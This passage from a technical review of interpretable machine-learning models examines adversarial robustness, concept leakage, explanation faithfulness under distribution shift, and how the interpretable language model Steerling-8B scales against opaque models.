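The larger average distance, 4,249, can't be the size of the change in scores needed to change the model's answer. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. Replacing one photograph's scores with those of another that gets a different answer is enough to change the answer, so the change needed is never larger than 17.7. The 4,249 must therefore come from how the distance was calculated. Even a distance of 14.3 is equivalent to switching about 204 of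 the 312 scores from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Sridhar also argues that a longer distance between concept scores makes the photograph harder to attack. If a pixel change of length 1 can move the concept scores by at most $L$, then moving them by 14.3 takes a pixel change of at least $14.3/L$. This bound is correct, but it is useful only if $L$ is small, and the study doesn't report $L$. In deep networks $L$ can be very large, and the new training could have raised it.

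The model with the new training kept its answers on two example photographs where the standard model's answers changed. Two examples are too few to establish a defence. The study also has no black box for comparison, so it can't show whether the concept layer made the model easier to attack.

### Prototype networks for text

The clearest gains for an interpretable design are in text classification. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual last step of three language models (BART, BERT and Electra) with one that classifies a text by its distance to stored prototypes. The comparison is fair in an important respect, because each prototype network and its black box share the same language model with the same layers frozen.

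The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, and to sort news stories into four topics and encyclopedia articles into nine categories. Five existing black-box attacks changed words or characters while trying to keep the meaning. Before any attack, the two models in each pair differed in accuracy by less than one point.

With the best settings, the prototype network was harder to fool than the black box in all 45 combinations of task, attack and language model. On average, the attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against the black boxes and 37.8% against the prototype networks. One attack fooled the BART black box on every film review it was used on, and the prototype version on 73.1%.

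However, the researchers chose the most robust settings from as many as 270 combinations for each language model. Averaged over all the settings, the attacks succeeded 47.6% of the time, an advantage of 12 points over the black boxes instead of 22. That is still substantial, but someone who can't test every combination against the attacks they will face should expect an advantage closer to 12 points.

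The advantage was less reliable on texts that had already fooled three other models. The prototype networks were more accurate than the black boxes in 93.7% of comparisons with the best settings, but in only 31.2% when results were averaged over settings.

Robustness fell with only two prototypes, probably because two can't capture enough different patterns. It also fell when training pulled the texts more tightly around their prototypes. Tighter clusters should make a prototype easier to interpret, because the texts nearest to it resemble it more, so here there was a trade-off between interpretability and robustness.

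One successful attack changed an article about a saint named Eigrad so that it described a "street of North Wales", and the model classified it under places instead of people. Its two most influential prototypes also changed from people to places, so a reader could see what had gone wrong. In the attacks by Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, the explanation changed but the answer didn't. Someone with access to a prototype network could also attack the explanation by substituting the network's prototypes.

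### Does a bottleneck remove weakness or move it?

The image results are more consistent with a concept bottleneck moving a model's weakness than removing it. The same CBM did better than its black box when an attack acted on the latent code, but worse when the attack acted on concepts. A CBM's answer changes only if its concept scores change, but an opaque network computes those scores from pixels, and Sinha and colleagues changed them easily when they attacked them directly. Earlier work they cite found that after-the-fact explanations are also easy to manipulate, so a black box avoids this problem only if no one adds an explanation to it.

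How a model was trained may matter more than whether it is interpretable. When Sinha and colleagues added altered images to the training of the joint CBM, the share of bird concepts they could remove fell from 66% to 32%. In the text study, black boxes trained on altered texts beat the prototype networks in 71.2% of comparisons on texts that had fooled other models. Rasheed and colleagues note that this kind of training usually helps less against attacks it didn't include. But it works on both black boxes and interpretable models, so a team has little reason to choose an interpretable design just to resist attacks.

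## Do their explanations stay true to the model on unusual inputs?

Only additive models' explanations reliably stay true to the model on unusual inputs. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM) or a prototype network, the displayed arithmetic stays exact, but the concept scores and prototypes may no longer mean what their labels suggest. Explanations fitted to a black box after training also get worse when the data shift, and their arithmetic isn't guaranteed to be exact.

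### The sum and the labels

Suppose a bird model gives "black wing" a score of 0.9 and multiplies it by a weight of 2, which adds 1.8 to the total for one species. An explanation that reports this contribution is true to the model for any image, however unusual, because the last step in Koh and colleagues' design uses only the scores.

A reader will also assume that a score of 0.9 for "black wings" means the bird probably has black wings. Training makes this roughly true for photographs like those in the training set, but nothing in the design makes it true for other photographs, so it needs testing. When noise reordered the concepts for the cockatoo photograph, the sum was still exact, but the top concepts no longer described the bird.

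The labels in a table are less likely to mislead, because a column of ages contains ages whatever the model does with them. Such a label becomes misleading only if the values in the column start to mean something different, as when the hospital in Münster changed how it measured blood-clotting time.

### How a concept score can carry the answer

Labels can also mislead on ordinary inputs, through leakage. Suppose a CBM has to tell two bird species apart and has only one concept, "black wing". Both species have black wings, so the concept is useless here, and a model that knew only its true value would be right half the time. The CBM can still get every bird right:

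1. The first half of the model gives photographs of species A a score of 0.95 and photographs of species B a score of 0.85.
2. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model correctly detects a black wing in every photograph. Its concept accuracy is 100%.
3. The last step computes 100 × (score − 0.9). The result is +5 for species A and −5 for species B.
4. The model answers "A" when the result is positive and "B" when it is negative, so it is always right. The only evidence it shows for either answer is a black wing.

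Training the two halves jointly encourages this leak. With the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer), lowering species B's score from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the average concept loss by about 0.056 but cuts the species loss by about 0.69. The weight on the concept loss would have to exceed 12 for the leak to raise the total loss. Even then, a steeper last step could separate 0.95 from 0.94, which would add only about a tenth as much to the concept loss.

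Suppose a new camera lowers every score by 0.06. Photographs of species A now score 0.89, so the model labels them all species B. The model still detects the black wing correctly and the displayed sum is still exact, so a user who checked both would find nothing wrong.

### Where the evidence for leakage came from

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found leakage in CBMs that grade arthritis in knee x-rays (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). They trained models that each used only one of the ten concepts, and compared each with a model that received the concept's true value. The table gives the RMSE for three of the concepts and for all ten together.

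| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 7 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, halves trained jointly | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| CBM, one half after the other | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| CBM, halves trained separately | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the jointly trained model predicted the grade much better than a model given the concept's true value, and almost as well as it did with all ten concepts. Its score for that concept must have contained other information about the grade. Separately trained models came close to the model given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that separate training may be the only method that works as intended.

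They also used methods that highlight the pixels a score depends on. On bird photographs, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. They warn that highlighting methods may not suit this purpose, but the results have a plausible cause in the dataset. Every training photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so a network can predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

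Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even if the first half of the model is trained without the answers to the final task. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only pictures of other digits, so both concepts were false for every picture. A second network used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept values would give 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%. A score depends on how far a picture lies from the network's boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances, so the scores carry information about which digit is in the picture.

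Leakage gets worse when concepts are missing. In another of their tests, the task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the CBM had concepts for only two of the numbers. If exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, so a model that uses only the two true concepts can't do better than chance in those cases, and its overall AUC is 0.875. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

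Rounding each score to yes or no removes the leak in the two-species example, since 0.95 and 0.85 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts are unrelated. Rounding doesn't prevent every leak, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input.

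### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write $c$ for a concept's true value, $\hat{c}$ for the model's score and $y$ for the answer. The score leaks information about the answer if

$$I(\hat{c};\, y) - I(c;\, y) > 0$$

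In the example where the two species are equally common, the true concept carries 0 bits of information about the species and the score carries 1 bit, so the leak is 1 bit. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, and Parisini and colleagues measure that leakage in the same way.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated a score of this kind for four designs, with one training run each. Leakage about the answer was 0.052 for a plain CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a leakage score near zero can mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer.

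High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts is much better at predicting the answer, those concepts are leaking information.

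An ordinary CBM is trained to predict each concept from its internal representation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes also training it to predict the representation from the concept, which discourages the representation from holding any other information.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model limited to such a list will be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for the CUB birds, a CBM with separately trained halves was 47.6% accurate. A version with 500 additional unnamed scores reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost equally well. The two models also used the named concepts similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same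 in both.

This is a good reason to allow some leakage when the alternative is a much less accurate model. But the extra 26 points of accuracy came from information that the named concepts don't describe, so for those birds the explanation leaves out what made the prediction correct. The argument is also weakest for unusual inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts and cause problems under distribution shift, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of deep networks and doesn't try to refute the concern.

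### Concepts learned from one set of pictures and used on another

Some CBMs learn their concepts from a separate set of labelled pictures. A model might learn "striped" from pictures of fabric, for example, and then have to detect stripes on birds. Its concept layer is then working on shifted data even when the bird photographs are ordinary.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect using generated pictures of objects such as a red striped square, so they knew every true concept. They trained several concept layers and tested each with two final steps: a classifier trained on the concept scores in the usual way, and a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right. With 36 possible answers, guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

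The table shows percentage accuracy on the task pictures. DINOv3 matches pictures to concept names, as CLIP does. Grounding DINO is a detector that searches a picture for a named thing.

| Source of the concepts | Concepts | Answers, trained last step | Answers, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Very different pictures, true labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
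| Task pictures, 25% random noise in the labels | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The concepts learned from very different pictures were 98% accurate on pictures of that kind but only 77% accurate on the task's pictures. The model still got essentially every answer right, because its trained last step had learned what the wrong concept scores meant for each class. Checking only the model's answers would therefore not reveal the errors in its concepts.

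Average concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO's labels gave 85% concept accuracy but only 4% correct answers under the fixed rule. Each picture has only three of the concepts, so a model that marks nearly all of them absent gets most labels right, and Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the detector had trouble detecting the concepts at all. With one set of pictures closer to the task, concept accuracy was only 70%, but the fixed rule got 99% of answers right, probably because the scores were in the right order but on the wrong side of the threshold.

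Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they average out during training, but systematic ones don't. If a labelling program marks "boat" wherever it detects water, the CBM will learn to label water as "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues propose looking for such mistakes by checking whether label errors correlate with the network's internal features. Of the three labelling programs, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation by a small margin, at 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet its concepts did worst under the fixed rule, so the correlation alone is a poor way to choose between labelling programs.

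Their test for shift is more practical. They train a classifier to tell the concept pictures from the task pictures, using the network's encodings. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the two sets is roughly

$$d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The value of $d$ is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never makes a mistake. An existing theorem shows that the concept error on the task pictures is at most the error on the concept pictures plus $d/2$, plus terms that should be small or constant here. At $d = 2$ this limit is at least 100%, so the theorem doesn't help when the two sets of pictures are very different. In the experiments, however, $d$ had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors. Calculating $d$ requires no concept labels for the new pictures, so a hospital could do it before using a model on its own x-rays. The correlation comes from only four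 sets of artificial pictures, so it may be weaker on real ones.

### Bird classifiers that compare birds with cars

Prototype networks have a similar problem with the meaning of their parts. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a recent prototype network that classifies the CUB birds, and replaced its stored bird parts with the most similar parts they could find in other photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three underlying networks.

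| Underlying network | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

The best model lost only 1.5 points when it compared birds with car parts, although the smallest model lost 6.7. In one case, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

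These models still use exactly the similarities and weights they display. But the reader assumes that two parts the network encodes as similar are alike in a way that matters for identifying a bird, and here that assumption is wrong. The same mismatch is harder to notice with real bird prototypes, because a person who sees two wings side by side will easily think of a reason why they match.

The result doesn't show that the original prototypes were useless, because Baniecki and Biecek chose car parts whose encodings were close to those of the bird parts, so most of the numbers in the calculation changed little. When they simply trained the models with car prototypes, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points. Accuracy depends on which encodings the model stores, but good accuracy doesn't show that the pictures attached to those encodings explain anything.

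A prototype network could still be safer on unusual inputs if it declined to answer when nothing matched. PIP-Net's developers reported that it could recognise unfamiliar inputs this way, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the result. They trained PIP-Net models on photographs of skin lesions and x-rays of bones, then tested them on photographs of birds. On average, the models accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar medical images, even with more favourable thresholds than the developers had proposed, and they never declined to answer. Baniecki and Biecek may have trained PIP-Net differently from its developers, but a hospital would also have to train its own version.

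Someone who controls training can also make a prototype network's explanations hide the real reason for its answers.

Baniecki and Biecek think CBMs are better protected against this kind of substitution. A CBM trained on labelled concepts has no stored pictures to replace, and a user can compare a named concept such as "bone spur" with the x-ray. They also expect a fixed list of concepts to leave less room for shortcuts, or at least to give the shortcuts names. But they didn't test a CBM, and their argument is strongest for concepts that people have labelled. They expect manipulation to be possible when software generates or labels the concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues got high accuracy from random concepts, which supports this caution.

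Prototype explanations may also be unstable on ordinary photographs. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, note earlier findings that compression artefacts can confuse ProtoPNet and that people shown the explanations often can't guess the model's prediction. They conclude that these models are not yet reliable enough to support human decisions. Their own evaluation applies 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets. In one dataset, of animals, they use different backgrounds in the training and test photographs to see whether the prototypes stay on the animal. This is a better test than the usual bird photographs, where a prototype that depends on foliage can go unnoticed.

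### Explanations fitted to black boxes

A team that rejects interpretable models for these reasons will usually still need to explain its black box, and the explanation can also fail under shift. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example. A black box outputs "yes" when the second of two features is positive. In the training data, the two features always have the same sign, so a rule that outputs "yes" when the first feature is positive matches the black box on every training case. If the features become independent, and each is positive half the time, the rule matches on only half the cases, although the black box hasn't changed.

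The researchers measured this on court, school and hospital records. For each dataset, they fitted explanations to a neural network using data on people from one place, such as a state, and tested them on people from another. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around it. ROPE, the researchers' own method, fits explanations to the worst case over a range of possible shifts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each explanation gave the same answer as the network, before and after the shift.

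| Method | Bail | School graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79 → 64 | 68 → 57 | 81 → 69 |
| SHAP | 76 → 66 | 67 → 59 | 83 → 68 |
| ROPE, best version | 82 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 78 |

In results from 2020, LIME and SHAP lost 12% to 19% of their original agreement with the model, and ROPE lost 3% to 7%. The test was harder on LIME and SHAP than everyday use would be, because both normally fit a new explanation for each case. In the test, a small set of explanations from the first place had to cover everyone in the second.

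Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that many after-the-fact, concept-based explanations of image models look convincing but are not faithful to the model, even without a shift in the inputs. They also tested older measures of faithfulness by replacing the concepts with random ones. This should lower the score, but the older measures failed the test.

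Interpretable models have an advantage because the sum they display agrees with the model on every input, while LIME's explanations disagreed with the network on 31% to 43% of cases after the shift. But this advantage covers only the sum. In the experiment with artificial pictures, concept accuracy fell from 98% to 77%, a different kind of loss that is comparable and would mislead a reader just as easily.

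### Does reading a model predict what it will do on new inputs?

An explanation would be especially useful on unusual inputs if it let people predict what the model will do. People can predict an additive model's output by looking up the input values on its curves, even for combinations that never occurred in the data. With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), they can work out the answer from the concept scores, but they can't tell in advance what scores an unusual image will get.

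In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether the internals of an ordinary network give any warning of how it will behave on unseen data. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, so it rejects "())(", where a bracket closes before its partner opens. All the models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. The researchers then tested them on strings that satisfied the first rule but not the second.

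On the new inputs, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few used only the first bracket, though this had no visible effect on ordinary strings. They can't have relied on it there, because it would have given only about 75% accuracy.

The models' internals helped predict which rule they would follow. Transformers contain attention heads, components that set how much weight each symbol gets. In some models, certain heads consistently distinguished the places in a string where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions.

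This is weaker than the explanation an additive model's curves provide. The researchers knew the two candidate rules in advance and could compare hundreds of similar models, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task. One common type of head also switched to a different pattern on new strings in a quarter of cases.

They then made every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly, which removed the telltale patterns. Models with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings, as expected if those heads helped apply it. Models with the other type became better at it, so those heads had worked against the rule even though they predicted it. The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. The effect of switching off a component on ordinary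 inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that component on other inputs.

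## Do interpretable language models keep up as they grow?

Interpretable language models come close to small opaque models on average, but they fall well behind on some tasks, and nobody has compared the two directly at a large scale. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, scores about 10% lower than the average of six opaque models of similar size. On the hardest mathematics test, it scores less than half their average. Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result because it runs a product built on the model, reports that the performance lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale. But the opaque models in its controlled comparison were each trained with less than 1/700 of the compute used for Steerling-8B.

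### How Steerling-8B scores a word

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it learned by filling in blanks. In training, the developers replaced random words with a mask symbol, and the model had to restore them. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats this until the block is full. (Strictly, each position holds a word or a word fragment.)

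Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly for interpretability. The model has learned to treat a mask as missing information, so a user can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by masking it and comparing the outputs. Left-to-right models normally train without masks, so masking a word gives them a kind of input they weren't trained on.

For each blank, the transformer produces a hidden state $h$, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would turn $h$ directly into scores for the candidate words. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

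$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, each with a fixed direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second covers 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model formed during training without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts don't capture. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position.

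The last step is linear, so the score of a candidate word $y$ splits in the same way. With $W_y$ for the word's own list of numbers,

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose a model is scoring "verdict" as the word to fill the blank in "The judge read out the ___". The named concept "criminal trials" has a strength of 0.9 and adds 2.0 to the score per unit of strength, so it contributes 1.8. "Baking" has a strength of 0.05 and contributes −0.1. If the discovered concepts contribute 1.1 in total and the remainder contributes 0.4, the score is 1.8 − 0.1 + 1.1 + 0.4 = 3.2. Setting only "criminal trials" to zero would lower the score to 1.4.

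### What the exact sum guarantees

The split is exact for every word, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the remainder is $h$ minus the two concept parts. The three parts therefore always add up to $h$, the same hidden state that would have reached the last step without a concept layer. You could split an ordinary model's hidden state just as exactly using random directions as "concepts".

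The effect of editing a concept also depends on whether the model recalculates the remainder. In the example, the score falls to 1.4 only if the remainder keeps its old value. If the model recalculated the remainder from the same $h$, it would grow by exactly the amount removed, and the score would still be 3.2.

Training is what could make the split meaningful. Besides predicting words, the model had to meet three further goals:

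- The strengths of the named concepts should match the labels on each passage.
- The discovered concepts should reproduce whatever the named ones leave out.
- The two groups should overlap as little as possible.

The developers also randomly dropped the remainder during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model would rely on it less.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The linear last step partly answers this objection, because each concept's term is part of the score. But the transformer computes $h$ before that step, and $h$ already contains everything the step uses. The concept layer describes the result of that computation without showing how the transformer reached it.

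Guide Labs offers two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output, by moving gradually from a mask to the actual word and adding up how sensitive the score is along the way. The other finds similar passages in the training data. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents these passages as showing where the model's knowledge originates. Madsen and colleagues are more careful and say that the method measures similarity, not causation, since a passage can resemble an output without having influenced it.

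### Does the cost of interpretability stay fixed?

For *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained left-to-right and diffusion models in three sizes, with and without a concept layer. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with the layer as without it, and they called the difference a "fixed tax".

Madsen and colleagues followed this with a more systematic study of the same four families. For each family they set four compute budgets, and at each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total cost stayed about the same. They then took the lowest loss at each budget. Loss here is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so lower is better. (For the diffusion models it is an estimate of an upper limit on that quantity.)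 The lowest losses roughly follow a power law:

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training and $\alpha$ is negative. A second formula adds a floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The table shows both results, with 90% confidence intervals for the floor.

| Family | Exponent $\alpha$ | Fall in loss for 10 times the compute | Estimated floor |
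|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, opaque | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right, concept layer | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, opaque | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, concept layer | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues describe the gap between interpretable and opaque models as a small, fixed offset but don't give a single figure for it. Instead, they report that the exponents change by 0.010 for left-to-right models and 0.019 for diffusion models. In their shorter summary, the lines for interpretable and opaque models have the same slope and a constant gap.

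The exponents show that the interpretable models' loss falls faster with scale, so if they start behind, the gap shrinks, and they would eventually overtake the opaque models if the trends continued. Madsen and colleagues give a sensible reason not to expect them to overtake. The library of named concepts is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The smallest interpretable models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look steeper.

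That explanation also weakens the claim of a fixed penalty. If a large handicap fades as the models grow, it could hide a smaller penalty that is increasing. The estimated floors are hard to take literally, because a floor should depend mainly on how unpredictable text is. There's no obvious reason why adding a concept layer would lower it by about 0.7.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) that Madsen and colleagues report. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the opaque families, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for the interpretable ones, a factor of 31. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only with Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no matching opaque model.

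The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The formula with a floor gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, which means that Steerling-8B typically gives the correct word about 10% less probability than predicted ($e^{-0.11} \approx 0.90$). A plain power law would have predicted about 2.25. The floor formula's accuracy suggests that a developer can use small interpretable models to plan a large one, but it doesn't show what an opaque model would have achieved with the same data and compute.

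Training that opaque model would settle the question at this size, but it would take a lot of compute, since the main training run for Steerling-8B used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days. Training one interpretable and one opaque model with 10²¹ operations each would take about a thirty-eighth as much compute in total, and would still extend the opaque side of the comparison to ten times its current training compute.

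### What a 10% deficit means task by task

Steerling-8B has no matched opaque version, so the best evidence on its capability is a comparison with other developers' models. The table gives scores in per cent from before the models were trained to follow instructions. Compute is approximate and relative to Steerling-8B, and the last column is the average of the six opaque models.

| Task | Steerling-8B | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaDA 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Gemma 1 7B | Llama 3 8B | Opaque average |
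|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 | – |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 81.2 | 79.1 | 77.7 |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 64.2 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 77.3 | 74.1 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 79.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
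| Questions on many academic subjects (MMLU) | 46.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 58.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 44.4 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 46.4 | 48.7 | 43.9 |
| Harder mathematics (Math) | 8.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 24.3 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 57.8 |

Steerling-8B's average score is 6.2 points (about 11%) below the average for the opaque models, which include two older models that it beats. It is 15.7 points (23%) below that of OLMo 2, the best of the six.

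The deficit also varies greatly between tasks. It is 4% on everyday physical reasoning and 21% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. It is 53% on the harder mathematics problems, of which Steerling-8B solves 8 in 100 and the opaque models solve about 17 on average. Steerling-8B is slightly ahead on arithmetic word problems.

Percentages can also understate a deficit on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. Each pronoun puzzle has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Steerling-8B scores 14.2 points above that, and the opaque models average 24.1 points above it. Steerling-8B's raw score is therefore 13% lower than the opaque models' average, but its margin over guessing is 41% smaller.

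LLaDA is the most relevant of the six because, like Steerling-8B, it is a diffusion model, and it used only about twice as much compute. It scores 10.2 points higher on average and solves almost four times as many of the harder mathematics problems, but Steerling-8B beats it on school science and everyday physical reasoning.

These scores can't establish how much of the deficit comes from the concept layer, because the models were trained on different data. After its main training run, Steerling-8B scored only 14.0% on arithmetic word problems because its data contained little mathematics. Training on a further 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with more mathematics and code, raised this to 44.4%. Its MMLU score had dropped during the main run, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to masking too many words at once. The same further training, with less masking, raised the MMLU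 score from 29.8% to 46.4%. Choices unrelated to interpretability can therefore change a score by more than the gaps in the table.

The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6% on six tests, about 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five opaque instruction-trained models. LLaDA scored 54.7%. For someone who wants an assistant, this comparison is more relevant than the one behind the 10% figure. The cause of the gap is again hard to determine, since the teams used different instruction data and methods.

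### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability in four ways:

- **Concept loss** compares the named concepts the model detects in a passage with the labels on that passage. Lower is better.
- **Independence loss** measures how strongly the named and discovered parts of the hidden state vary together. Lower is better.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts instead of the remainder, ignoring plus and minus signs. Higher is better.
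- **Concept alignment** is an AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes most fit its name. Higher is better.

All four measures improved with training compute, in both left-to-right and diffusion models. The trends are noisy, since compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation. Model size and amount of text, treated as separate factors, together explained 62% to 94%. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two groups apart, while more text mainly improved alignment. Ismail and colleagues, using different measures, had found that concept detection stayed flat as their models grew and only the separation between the parts improved.

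The table compares the values that the compute trend predicted for Steerling-8B with the ones Madsen and colleagues measured.

| Measure | Predicted | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept contribution of 0.876 includes discovered concepts as well as named ones, so people can read less than 88% of each prediction. In the "verdict" example, the named concepts contribute 1.7, the discovered ones 1.1 and the remainder 0.4. The concept contribution is therefore 2.8/3.2, or 87.5%, and the named share is 53%. If the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the discovered ones 2.7, the concept contribution would still be 87.5%, but the named share would be 3%.

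Training encourages a high share whether or not the named concepts contribute much, because the discovered concepts learn to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out. Someone could examine a discovered concept and name it later, but the name would be an after-the-fact explanation and, like any such explanation, could be wrong. The share that passes through named concepts alone would be a more useful measure.

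The remainder matters more than its small share suggests. Guide Labs found that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a remainder, its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same design with one. Guessing scores 25%, so leaving out the remainder almost halved the model's improvement over guessing.

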